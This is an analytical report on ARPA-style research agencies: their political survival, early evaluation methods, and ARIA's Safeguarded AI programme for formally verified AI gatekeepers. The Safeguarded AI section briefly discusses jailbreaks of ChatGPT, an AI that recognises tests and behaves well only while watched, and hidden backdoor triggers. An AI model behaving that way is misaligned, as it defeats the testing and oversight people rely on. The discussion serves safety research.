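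The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the reorganisation would bring uncertainty and a loss of focus. Ben Johnson, a former adviser to science ministers, expected a period of "policy flux" and perhaps a complete redesign of science policy, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026). The reorganisation did not reduce ARIA's planned budget. But McDonald told the Commons science committee that BIST had to start looking for Clifford's successor within months of its creation. Choosing that successor will give ministers some influence over the agency.

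### SPRIND under three German coalitions

A coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats under Angela Merkel founded SPRIND in 2019. A coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats passed the SPRIND Freedom Act in 2023. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats have governed together again since 2025, under Friedrich Merz, and have continued to use the agency. The Social Democrats belonged to all three coalitions, so SPRIND has never operated under a government without one of its founding parties.

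In October 2026 SPRIND started a nuclear fusion programme that pays companies, especially start-ups, for reaching milestones. The research ministry commissioned it as part of the government's technology strategy, according to SPRIND's *NÄCHSTER SCHRITT ZUM FUSIONSKRAFTWERK*. This suggests ministers trust SPRIND with important work, but it also means ministers chose the subject.

More work of this kind might crowd out SPRIND's own ideas unless its budget also grows. The ministry's draft budget for 2027 is about €22 billion, roughly the same as in 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Forschungsetat für 2027 im Vergleich zum aktuellen Jahr auf gleichem Niveau*). That leaves little room for SPRIND to expand without cuts elsewhere in the ministry.

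### Copies that stalled, ended or never opened

HSARPA had a firmer legal basis than IARPA or SPRIND, because the Homeland Security Act of 2002 created it along with its parent department. It started poorly and lost its DARPA veterans under the president who had signed the law, so a change of government did not cause these problems.

ARPA-I was supposed to do for transport what ARPA-E does for energy. Congress authorised it in the infrastructure law of 2021 and provided $3.2 million in fiscal 2023 to get it started. That could pay for planning and a few staff, but not for a portfolio of research programmes. The agricultural agency AgARDA, which Congress had authorised three years earlier, was similarly underfunded.

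ARPA-E could have ended up the same way. Congress authorised it in 2007 but gave it no real budget until the 2009 economic stimulus, which provided $400 million at once. That money let ARPA-E hire directors and fund projects across the country before it first faced a serious threat of closure, an opportunity ARPA-I has never had.

In Canada, the Liberal Party's 2021 election platform promised an agency modelled on DARPA, with C$2 billion to start. The party won the election, but the government's 2022 budget proposed a different kind of innovation agency, intended mainly to help companies invest in research. The plan changed even though the same party and prime minister stayed in office.

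Japan's ImPACT also ended without a change in the governing party, when its five-year fund ran out. Officials kept part of its approach in its successor, Moonshot.

### Four explanations for survival

A founding law makes abolishing an agency slower and more public, but it wasn't enough for HSARPA, ARPA-I or AgARDA. Special protection from closure isn't essential, since SPRIND has thrived without it. When the energy department withheld ARPA-E's money, a law gave auditors grounds to object. That case suggests that a law setting aside a specific sum protects an agency better than one that only says it should exist.

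Support from legislators best explains why the American agencies survived. Congress repeatedly gave ARPA-E and ARPA-H more than the president requested. But it also voted to create ARPA-I and AgARDA and then failed to fund them properly, so the support has to come from the members who write the annual budget. Those members change over time. Alexander left the Senate in January 2021, and ARPA-E's recent cuts came later, though the two may be unrelated.

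Support in the legislature explains much less about why the European agencies, ARIA and SPRIND, survived. British and German governments normally have a majority in parliament. Both agencies survived because the new governments wanted them, so neither parliament had to stop ministers from closing one.

**Spread of beneficiaries.** An agency that funds people in many places and industries should have more allies. ARPA-E cultivated allies through its annual summit, and medical groups lobby for ARPA-H. But EERE has a much larger budget to distribute than ARPA-E, and the House still proposed a deeper cut for EERE than for ARPA-E. ARIA's budget grew even though its money was concentrated in London and nearby regions. An agency also needs money before it can have beneficiaries. Better transport research might help people in every American state, but ARPA-I has no projects for them to defend.

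The timing of events counts against the idea that these agencies survive because of early successes. ARIA spent only £16.5 million on research and development in 2024–25, just before the Treasury promised it at least £1 billion. ARPA-H also kept its full budget before it had any proven benefit for patients. ImPACT's two best-known commercial successes, the sale of OriCiro to Moderna and Synspective's stock-market listing, came several years after the programme had ended.

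Evidence of success can still help an agency's supporters. The National Academies published a favourable assessment of ARPA-E in 2017, the year the White House first proposed closing it. The House nevertheless proposed a large cut in 2025.

Agencies may also survive by being useful to whoever is in power. ARPA-H moved towards chronic disease and longevity, IARPA joined Gabbard's plan for faster delivery, and SPRIND took on fusion for the German government. Broad missions made these changes easy. But this doesn't explain why ARPA-E survived the first Trump administration, when the White House wanted to close it and Congress overruled the White House. The nine cases are too few and too different to show how much each factor contributed.

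### Survival of the name and survival of managers' freedom

ARIA has probably kept the most freedom through a change of government. Its directors have the same powers under Labour as they had under the Conservatives. ARPA-E's directors seem to have kept their powers too, but they have less money.

New leaders at ARPA-H and IARPA have tied programmes more closely to the administration's priorities. A government may reasonably set the broad aims of an agency it pays for, but the ARPA model starts to fail when officials choose individual programmes or end them for reasons unrelated to their results. Neither agency publishes enough about who proposed new programmes and who stopped old ones to show whether officials have done this.

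An agency can also lose its independence without a political attack, in ways that its budget would not show. HSARPA kept its name after many of the people who knew how to run an ARPA had left. Officials added a layer of supervision over Moonshot's managers to try to fix weaknesses they had found in ImPACT.

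## How can an agency be judged before its results are in?

Governments had to set budgets for ARIA, ARPA-H and SPRIND long before anyone could know whether their research would succeed. A good agency can easily go for years without a breakthrough, so at this stage evaluators can learn more by comparing an agency's early results with what experts expected, and with what happened to the proposals it rejected, than by counting breakthroughs. They can only make these comparisons if the agency keeps the right records from the start. ARIA collects a lot of information about the teams it funds but has published little of it, and its first formal review is not due until 2032.

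### Why a blank record says so little

Suppose an agency runs 20 programmes, each with a 5 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If a second agency is twice as good, with a 10 per cent chance per programme, the chance that all 20 of its programmes fail is still 0.90²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

A blank record is therefore about three times as likely at the weaker agency. This is some evidence, but weak grounds for closing an agency. Comparing the two agencies directly is not much more informative. If both ran 20 programmes, the better one would have more breakthroughs only about 61 per cent of the time. They would tie 21 per cent of the time, and the worse one would be ahead 17 per cent of the time. An evaluator would need more than 400 programmes from each agency to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with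 a standard statistical test, and ARIA had approved 15 by March 2026.

These percentages are invented, and real agencies may be harder to compare. Programmes in the same field can succeed or fail together, which makes each one less informative. Breakthroughs also differ in value, so one success may matter more than all the others combined. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the political decision about an agency's future will come before anyone can accurately measure how often it finds one-in-a-thousand ideas. If each programme had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, all 20 programmes would fail 98 per cent of the time.

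Results also arrive late, and several funders usually share the credit. DSIT, the science and technology department that sponsored ARIA until July 2026, acknowledges both problems in its evaluation strategy (DSIT, 2025). Credit is hard to assign even for DARPA's best-known success, the Arpanet, which was the forerunner of the internet. *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* (Grove, 2026) reports that Terence Kealey, a former university vice-chancellor who writes about research policy, questions whether DARPA made technology advance faster than it would have done anyway. DARPA paid for the Arpanet, but Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had independently developed packet switching, the method of sending data in small blocks that the Arpanet relied on.

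### Measuring how an agency works

The earliest evidence comes from an agency's own conduct, such as how fast it hires, signs contracts and launches programmes. The National Academies note that the results of innovative work are inherently noisy, so researchers have often studied how an organisation behaves instead. These measures can reveal a badly run agency within a year or two.

Measures of how an agency is run can't show whether the ARPA model works. An evaluator who gives an agency credit for empowering its managers has already assumed that empowered managers produce better research. Activity targets can also reward the wrong thing. ARIA aimed to open seven new programmes for proposals in 2025–26 and opened eight, but the extra programme is an achievement only if it was worth running.

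Milestones give more information about the research itself. They also let an agency stop weak projects on stated grounds. Renaissance Philanthropy argues that credible decisions to cut or expand a project need measurable milestones and a regular timetable. But teams may choose easy milestones. Steven Chu, who set up ARPA-E as US energy secretary, told Grove that researchers tend to do work that is sure to succeed so they get a good progress report. ARPA-E therefore asked teams which parts of a project had to work for the whole to succeed, and pushed them to tackle those first. A team that does this may miss more milestones than one that starts with safer work, but make better use of the money.

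The number of terminated projects is just as ambiguous. A director who terminates few projects may have chosen well or may be avoiding difficult conversations, and one who terminates many may be decisive or may have chosen badly. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know what the director expected at the start, why each project ended and what the agency did with the money it saved.

### Patents, papers and private money

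Early outputs such as private investment are easy to count, but the ARPA-E studies show how hard it is to work out what the agency contributed to them. Private investment also impresses politicians. Chu said that private money following within months was "the only thing we could point to, in spades", and he thought the resulting reputation was vital when the first Trump administration tried to close ARPA-E.

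Chu also said that investors were not well equipped to evaluate the technology themselves, so an assessment by ARPA-E's scientists was useful to them. If so, some may have invested because of the agency's endorsement rather than progress in the laboratory. The endorsement would still be a useful service, but the investment would not show that the research had succeeded.

Kealey worries about the opposite, that companies use public grants for research they would otherwise have paid for themselves. He says strong German data show this effect. Total private investment cannot show whether this has happened, because a company that raises £10 million after a grant might have raised £15 million without it. The question matters for ARIA because by May 2025 it had directed 48 per cent of its funding to start-ups and other companies.

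Comparing an agency's outputs with those of another group gives better evidence of its effect than counting its outputs alone. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study of inventors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that those funded by DARPA were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies. This does not prove that DARPA caused the difference, since its managers may choose more sociable researchers.

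### Finding out what would have happened anyway

When a funder ranks proposals and funds those above a cutoff, the proposals just above the cutoff are almost the same as those just below it, so later differences between the two groups are mostly due to the funding. Comparing the two groups works badly for an ARPA-style agency because its managers can overrule the ranking, as ARPA-E's directors often did. The winners then also differ from the rejected proposals in whatever qualities led the director to choose them.

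Following rejected applicants is still worthwhile. If most of them quickly find money elsewhere for the same work, the agency is probably funding things that would have happened without it. If they give up and nobody else takes up the idea, the case that the agency's funding makes a difference is stronger. An agency should ask applicants for permission to contact them later, since the study of ARPA-E's start-ups could identify only a small share of the applicants ARPA-E had rejected.

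Choosing some projects by lottery would give a cleaner comparison. An agency could reject the weak proposals, fund the outstanding ones, and choose at random among those it found hard to rank. Apart from chance differences, only the funding would then distinguish the lottery's winners from its losers. But the lottery is likely to involve few teams. Suppose 30 of 60 teams win, and half of the winners build a working prototype, compared with a quarter of the losers. The gap is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 24. The agency would need to combine several rounds to learn much, and even then it would learn only how funding affects borderline proposals.

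A different lottery could test the director's judgement. The agency would list the proposals that the director wanted but reviewers ranked too low to fund, and those that reviewers ranked high enough but the director would reject. It would fund a random half of each list. This would fill the main gap in the ARPA-E research, which has no results for high-scoring proposals that directors turned down. However, directors would lose control of part of their portfolio, and they might put more effort into the projects they had wanted. It would be safer to try this with small seed grants than with a £60 million programme.

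### Forecasts and case histories

Once a technology exists, people tend to think it was inevitable. An agency can guard against this by asking outside experts, before a programme starts, how likely each milestone is and when they would expect the result without the programme. If the experts gave a set of milestones an average chance of 20 per cent and the teams reached 40 per cent of them, the director either chose and managed the work well or saw an opportunity that the experts had underrated.

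Forecasts work poorly for the breakthroughs themselves, because it takes a great many programmes to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. If each programme has a 5 per cent chance of success, a forecaster who correctly says 5 per cent can expect a score of 0.095 on the Brier scale that IARPA used in its forecasting tournament, where lower is better, while one who wrongly says 10 per cent can expect 0.100. It is better to ask about events within two or three years that could plausibly go either way. Even then, the experts in a small field may be competitors or friends of the funded teams. A director could also make the results look better by setting milestones that outsiders wrongly think are hard.

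Case tracing follows an idea through documents and interviews to find out who did what. It is the best way to see a manager's contribution. For example, Azoulay and colleagues recount how Robert Taylor, who ran the Arpanet programme, gave the contract to a team he had assembled instead of to the defence company Raytheon, because he thought the team was a better cultural fit. A history like this can show that the manager made a decisive choice, but not that Raytheon would have failed.

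People also tend to write histories of successful projects. An evaluator can correct for this by choosing cases at random from all the projects an agency has funded, including the ones it stopped. Limited access to records is another obstacle. In 2018 Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom DARPA had ever allowed into its internal archives.

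### The official evaluations compared

Outside evaluators have examined ARPA-E and SPRIND after about five or six years. ARIA can wait almost twice as long.

| Agency | Timing | Evaluator | Data | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | Assessment published in 2017, covering its first six years | Committee of the National Academies | Anonymised internal records, interviews and case studies | Outside committee, but it relied on ARPA-E for project data |
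| ARPA-H | Required by law; no evaluation of its research yet | National Academies | Evaluators may see confidential business information | Outside body with strong access |
| SPRIND | Funding by the end of 2024; ministry's supervision by January 2026 | Team led by Fraunhofer ISI for the funding evaluation | Mainly interviews, surveys and SPRIND's records | The research ministry commissioned it, and Fraunhofer ISI also worked with SPRIND |
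| ARIA | First formal review in 2032 | Not yet named | Sponsoring department has a right of access to all records and staff | Depends on who carries it out |

ARIA's timetable comes from DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out how the agency and its sponsoring department work together. The department can begin a review before 2032 only if ARIA agrees, and it must justify doing so in light of the agency's independence. ARIA and the department could change these terms without a new Act of Parliament. They were due to review and update the agreement by January 2026, but ARIA still referred to the February 2023 version in its annual report that July.

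ARIA's formal review falls in 2032, the same year ministers gain the power to dissolve the agency by regulation. Staff will have a reason to play down failures, because the review's findings could help to close the agency. An earlier review with less at stake might get franker answers.

An audit is another way to judge ARIA before its results are in. Under the framework agreement, the head of the National Audit Office may examine whether ARIA has used its money well, with access to documents held by the teams ARIA funds. The agreement does not require ARIA's consent for this. Auditors could check whether directors moved money when projects missed their milestones, though they are less able to judge the science.

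DSIT asked for much earlier evidence about the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). It commissioned an evaluation of the institute's first two years, due to report by early 2026, so that the institute could act on the lessons while it was still developing. DSIT also planned to require an evaluation steering group for every programme above £40 million that went to its investment committee. All seven of ARIA's first programmes cost more than that, but ARIA does not have to submit them for the department's approval.

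DSIT generally expects programmes to spend between 1 and 10 per cent of their budgets on evaluation, with a lower share for expensive programmes. Even 1 per cent of Safeguarded AI's £59 million would be £590,000, which could pay for expert forecasts and several years of following up applicants.

### What ARIA measures

ARIA says the real test is whether its work transforms lives, which could take decades. In the meantime it looks for progress in three areas, which ARIA's *Building for breakthroughs* (2025), its corporate plan, defines as follows:

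- *Capabilities* are new discoveries, approaches and demonstrations.
- *Communities* are new networks of people and areas of research.
- *Capital* is new investment in British research, including new companies and products.

These are sensible things to track, but the early evidence for them is uneven. Under capabilities, the corporate plan cites interest from other governments, attention at a leading AI conference and a prize organisation's plans to raise money for a competition on programmable plants. These examples suggest that people find ARIA's ideas exciting, but they don't show that its teams can do something new. ARIA's first programmes had only recently started, so there was probably little else to report.

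In May 2025 ARIA said its funding had "catalysed" eight new start-ups and seven new British subsidiaries of foreign firms. By February 2026 Pippy James, then its chief product officer, was reporting 15 new companies and another nine that had set up a UK headquarters. ARIA has not explained how it decides whether it catalysed a company, so the growth could partly reflect a change in what it counts.

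A more thorough exercise began in 2025. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2025) invited bids from research firms for about 149 roughly hour-long interviews with 120 funded teams, nine activation partners, eight programme directors and 12 other senior staff. The contractor would combine the answers with the teams' quarterly reports, look for early signs of results and write six to eight case studies. ARIA (2025) lists the interviews as annual in its procurement plans. Repeating them each year would let ARIA see how teams' expectations changed without having to rely on their memories in 2032.

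As an evaluation, however, the exercise has serious gaps. Everyone on the interview list works for ARIA or receives money from it, and the list includes no rejected applicants. ARIA wanted the report for internal use only, but it also wanted the text to be useful for "story-telling" to outsiders. A contractor asked both to evaluate and to supply stories has a reason to choose attractive cases, and outsiders could see those stories without the findings that might qualify them.

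ARIA has since started to evaluate every programme once a year and has set benchmarks for the progress and speed of its projects. These should help its managers decide where to put money. But the annual report does not include the benchmarks or any programme's results against them. ARIA promises that its 2026–27 report will include findings from an external review of the board's effectiveness, but that review will not cover what the research has achieved.

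### Does measurement make managers cautious?

Defenders of ARPA-style agencies worry that evaluation will bring back the caution these agencies were meant to escape. The National Academies cite theoretical work by the economist Gustavo Manso that supports this worry. Manso distinguishes between improving a known technology and exploring for a new one. Short-term rewards and strict rules for ending failed work suit improvement. Exploration involves wasted effort and many early failures, so people will attempt it only if they have time and their funder tolerates failure. A director whose reputation depended on this year's patents would have a strong incentive to fund low-risk projects.

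But the harm this argument describes comes from rewarding and punishing people for early results, and an agency can record those results without doing either. Chu's ARPA-E reviewed projects every quarter and stopped funding those that failed, but it did not hold a failure against researchers when they next applied. ARIA itself has funded 12 nine-month projects on AI systems that plan and run experiments, and designed them to expose the systems' failures as well as their successes.

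An agency also needs to measure its work in order to improve. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that ARPA agencies could vary the length of directors' terms, the frequency of reviews, the duration of projects and the amount of funding, and then compare the results. ARIA could, for instance, review some seed projects every quarter and others twice a year. Without consistent records, it would have to rely on its directors' impressions of which schedule worked better.

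Publication is the harder issue, because a figure that ministers can see may become a target even if nobody intends it. George Freeman, a former science minister who backed ARIA, told Grove that its leaders should explain its strategy and performance to Parliament, but that ministers should not control it. An agency could meet both conditions by publishing information about the whole agency every year, such as the number of projects stopped and why, while an outside evaluator keeps the records of individual directors and projects until a programme ends. This would protect a director during a risky programme without letting the agency rewrite its original expectations.

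### What to record when a programme starts

Most of the methods above fail if the agency tries to reconstruct the information later. A short record made at launch would be enough to support them:

- The result the director hopes for, who would use it, and what evidence that user would need before adopting it.
- Forecasts by the director and by outside experts of the chance of reaching each major milestone, and of when the same result would arrive without the programme.
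- The findings that would lead the director to stop or shrink a project, followed by a dated note of each change, the reason for it and where the money went.
- Every full proposal, with the reviewers' scores, the director's reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and the applicant's permission for follow-up over at least ten years.
- The name of an evaluator who does not report to the director, with a budget and dates for an early review and a later one.

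## What did Safeguarded AI set out to prove, and could it work?

Safeguarded AI set out to show that an AI system could do valuable work in the physical world with a mathematically guaranteed limit on the harm it might cause. The method works in principle, and AI models have made proofs much easier to produce since the programme began. But a guarantee is only as reliable as the description of the world it is based on. Engineers can describe a computer program or a power grid fairly well, but nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how people will respond to a capable AI. The approach therefore looks promising for software and some kinds of machinery, and much less so as a general answer to the risks of AI.

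David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, designed the programme and published the first version of his thesis in February 2024. The updated version, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), relies on a framework he developed with 16 other researchers, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that come with a numerical safety guarantee based on an explicit model of the world.

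### Why Dalrymple wanted more than testing

AI companies check the safety of frontier models mainly by testing them. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to a model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Dalrymple accepts that both methods find real problems, but he argues that finding none proves little, because users will try prompts that the testers did not think of and will build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

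Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, serious failures are probably rare on similar roads. But other drivers may learn that the car always gives way and drive more aggressively around it, so the old figure may no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues worry most about an AI that can recognise a test and behaves well only while the test lasts. A proof that covered every possible input would not depend on testers seeing such a system misbehave. It could also rule out hidden triggers like those in IARPA's TrojAI programme, as long as the specification forbade the behaviour they set off.

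Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A deeper theory of structures later helped cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the case for better theory more strongly than the case for formal proof, because engineers also made bridges safer with generous margins and regular inspection.

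### How the gatekeeper would work

The framework has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. The *specification* sets out which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, ideally by producing a proof certificate that others can check.

Suppose an AI proposes a new controller for the batteries on a power grid. The process would go roughly like this:

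1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a world model of how supply, demand and the batteries behave.
2. They agree a specification, such as a limit of one in a million on the chance of a blackout in the next hour.
3. An AI designs the controller and searches for a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. If it is valid, the gatekeeper lets the controller act. Otherwise the AI has to try again.

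The engineers don't have to trust the AI that found the proof. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, like the solution to a sudoku. The checker can therefore be simple enough for people to verify by hand, even if the AI is too complicated for anyone to understand.

The world model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, engineers know the odds, as with a component that fails once in every thousand uses. In the second, they know only what might happen, as with an attacker whose plans they cannot guess, so the proof must cover the worst possibility the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues say the model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and should err on the side of caution.

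Guarantees also vary in strength. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets its specification, and the next strongest is a proven upper limit on the chance that it fails. The updated thesis also allows estimates that approach the correct value only as the computer runs longer. This gave researchers more options, but such an estimate can still be wrong by an unknown amount when the computer stops.

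Dalrymple wanted to use frontier models to build the gatekeeper. Some would help people write world models and specifications, and others would search for proofs. A further training process would turn a frontier model into a neural network that was easier to verify. Proving in advance that this network was safe in every situation might take an impossible amount of computing, so the gatekeeper could instead check decisions as they arose. It would also compare incoming data with the world model and switch to a backup controller if something looked wrong. The backup would perform worse but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

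### A certificate worked by hand

A very small example shows what a certificate contains and how it can mislead. Let x be the amount by which a machine has drifted from its target. At each step the controller halves the drift, and then a random disturbance w adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability:

x′ = 0.5x + w

The machine starts at x = 0 and becomes unsafe if x reaches 10 or −10. The specification requires the chance of becoming unsafe within three steps to be at most 5 per cent.

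An AI offers the function V = x²/100 as the core of its proof. V is zero at the start, is never negative, and is at least 1 whenever the machine is unsafe. The checker now needs to know how quickly V can grow on average. Squaring the equation for x′ gives 0.25x² + xw + w². The middle term averages out to zero because w is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and w² is always 1. Therefore:

expected V after one step = 0.25V + 0.01

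This is never more than V + 0.01, so the expected value of V rises by at most 0.01 a step and is at most 0.03 after three steps. Treating the machine as frozen once it becomes unsafe ensures that early harm is counted, because V is then at least 1 in every case where harm has occurred. If the chance of harm were more than 3 per cent, the expected value of V would be more than 0.03, which is impossible. The chance of harm is therefore at most 3 per cent, and the checker accepts the certificate.

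Mathematicians call a function like V a barrier certificate, which is one of the kinds of proof Dalrymple says his programme might use. The 3 per cent limit is very cautious, because x never reaches 2 in this world model and so the real chance of harm is zero. The limit also rises by one percentage point with every step, so this certificate would guarantee nothing after 100 steps, and a guarantee that long would need a better proof.

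Now suppose the real disturbances are +6 or −6. Three disturbances of +6 would take x from 0 to 6, then 9, then 10.5. Of the eight equally likely sequences of three disturbances, only the two in which all three have the same sign lead to harm, so the real chance of harm is 25 per cent. That is more than eight times the guaranteed limit, even though the proof is still valid, because the proof relies on a false world model.

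A correct world model would have prevented the mistake. With disturbances of 6, the expected value of V could rise by 0.36 a step, which gives a useless limit of 108 per cent over three steps, and the checker would have rejected the certificate. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the same gap in ordinary software, where a proof connects a program to its specification but not the specification to the world.

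Engineers could protect themselves by assuming the worst, but the checker might then reject a safe machine. If they let the disturbances be any size up to 2, the guaranteed limit would become 12 per cent. The checker would reject the machine because this limit exceeds 5 per cent, even though x could never reach 4.

Monitoring could also help. The first disturbance of 6 would move the machine further than the world model allows, so the gatekeeper could switch to the backup controller two steps before any harm was possible. But this works only if the first disturbance outside the model's limits is too small to cause harm by itself. If the disturbances were nearly always 1 but very occasionally 12, the first 12 would cause an accident before the gatekeeper had any warning.

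### Three technical areas for three doubts

Dalrymple divided the programme into technical areas (TAs), each meant to disprove a claim that he expected sceptics to make:

| Area | The sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration | Planned awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A language and software that let experts without mathematical training write world models and specifications, plus a proof checker | Up to £3.5m for the first year of theory |
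| TA2, Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | A controller that beats uncertified ones in a simulation of an important system | £18m for one non-profit organisation |
| TA3, Applications | Nobody would use such a system | A working system that an organisation keeps in regular use | Small early awards, then probably two to four full teams |

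Dalrymple thought that any one of these demonstrations would be valuable, and that all three together would show a practical route to safe and very powerful AI. ARIA was more cautious in public. Its 2024 notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, says the £59m programme "explores if it's possible" to verify the safety of AI systems.

According to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the theory money was for 10 to 16 awards, so the average award would be about £220,000 to £350,000. Dalrymple expected the theorists to change course as often as every month if a different problem looked more useful. He planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work. TA1 would also pay social scientists to work out how people affected by an AI system could agree on acceptable risks.

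The £18m for TA2 was by far the largest award, at about 30 per cent of the budget. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, says that up to five teams had three and a half months to develop full proposals. Dalrymple wanted one organisation with strict security because a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also work for harmful ones. TA1 would be open to everyone, so that rival companies and countries could check each other's certificates. He listed whether the UK had strong enough candidates for TA2 as an open question. ARIA later reshaped these areas as frontier AI improved.

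The applications teams were to set the tests for TA2's work, which would have given the programme some of the independent measurement that IARPA uses. ARIA had planned to issue its first call for applications teams last. After early feedback, it moved that call up to second so that users' needs could influence the research.

Dalrymple required an early application to involve a system that scientists already understood and could measure, and whose behaviour was not too sensitive to its starting conditions. There also had to be an existing method to compare it with and potential benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. He suggested balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, planning clinical trials and directing 5G signals, among other uses.

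### Can anyone model people and physics well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that the proposal promises far stronger guarantees than engineering has ever delivered. He compares it with the models that structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a building or bridge. Dalrymple and colleagues want to add a formal specification to such models and get very strong guarantees from them. Dickson points out that no drone comes with a proof that it cannot crash, and a drone is much simpler than most situations in which a powerful AI might cause harm.

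People are especially hard to model. They change their behaviour in response to an AI, as the aggressive drivers do in the self-driving example, and some will look for whatever the model has left out. Proving that a chatbot could not cause a financial panic, for example, would require a model of what millions of people might believe and do.

Much of the dispute concerns a more ambitious paper than Dalrymple's. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that provably safe infrastructure could stop an attack in which terrorists use advanced AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. This approach would be hopeless if it required a model of the virus, the drones and the crowd below.

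A more practical plan is to guard a few essential steps. A machine that makes DNA could reject any order without a valid certificate, and proving that it does so would not require a model of terrorists or epidemics. This leaves much less to model, but someone must still decide which DNA sequences are dangerous, and attackers may find a machine without the safeguard.

Even a computer chip can break the assumptions behind a proof. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells over and over until nearby bits flip, which can reveal secret keys. The attack exploits the electronics, so it can work even when the software has been proved correct. DARPA's HACMS programme had the same weakness, since its proofs assumed that the hardware worked. Omohundro sees Rowhammer as a reason to extend formal methods to hardware and design chips that provably behave as intended. That would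 prevent one attack, but the new proof would need a model of the chip's physics, which could also leave something out.

Dalrymple's best defence against Dickson's objection is his choice of applications. Engineers already model power grids and telephone networks closely enough to run them. He also wanted guarantees that cover only a limited period, and a controller recertified every hour needs a world model that is accurate for only an hour. But his longer list of possible applications includes infectious diseases and research planning, where the objection is much harder to answer. Success on a power grid would not show that the method could work in those fields.

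His ultimate aim was for people to use safeguarded AI to strengthen society against "rogue" AI systems outside their control. But he wanted the programme's specifications to focus on harm that starts inside the safeguarded system, so its certificates would not necessarily cover an attack by another AI.

### Who writes the specification, and is it right?

Even with a perfect world model, the proof could guarantee something other than what people want. For example, a specification that limits the number of homes without power might let a controller cut off the same village whenever demand is high. Dalrymple and colleagues give the gap between what people specify and what they intend as one of the main reasons to worry about advanced AI.

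Their framework requires a definition of harm, which even philosophers find difficult to give. One of Dalrymple's example specifications limits the chance that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway, but an AI could also meet the specification by standing by during an emergency it could easily have prevented. Engineers would have to add another rule for that case and check whether the two rules conflicted.

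Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications together, or a range of them with different weights, so that one bad definition does less damage. They also want society to decide collectively how much risk is acceptable. The programme planned software that would let people explore what a specification allowed and look for loopholes. These precautions are reasonable, but they move part of the problem back to human review and testing, which the proofs were supposed to improve on.

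AI can help write specifications, but less reliably than it writes proofs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents. It found that when AI systems translate ordinary language into formal rules, the result usually has the correct form but often the wrong meaning. This mistake is dangerous because the checker will accept a valid proof even if the rule isn't what people intended.

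*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends special care before letting AI produce both the specification and the proof. If the same model gets the task wrong in both, the two will still agree. The paper advises reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, for instance by fuzzing (running a program on many random or unusual inputs).

### How AI changed the cost of proofs

In 2024 it was reasonable to object that proofs took far too much work. The proof of seL4, the small operating-system kernel that helped justify HACMS, took 20 person-years. In the discussion under Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that the limited past use of formal methods was weak evidence about the future. AI systems were quickly getting better at writing proofs, and he cited experts who expected them to reach PhD level by 2026.

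Dalrymple was right about the direction of progress. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* says that frontier models crossed a threshold in formal proof in late 2025. An AI can now keep proposing proofs, many of them wrong, while an ordinary program rejects the bad ones, which is the division of labour he had proposed.

Two projects from autumn 2026 show that AI could by then prove properties of real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google describe proofs about libsignal, the code that implements the messaging service Signal's protocol. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines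 of proof. People still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works that the proofs depend on.

That is about 250 lines of machine-checked proof for every line that somebody needs to get right. The ratio is very good for software, because a team can realistically review 26,000 lines, and a processor follows published rules that a world model can copy almost exactly. A hospital or a city has no comparable set of rules, so making proofs easier to produce helps much less there.

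In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked an AI to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They agree that the bugs were real but say the exercise did not show that the rest of the code was correct. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this kind of work and so benefits if specifications remain difficult, but the review of AI agents also identified specification as a bottleneck.

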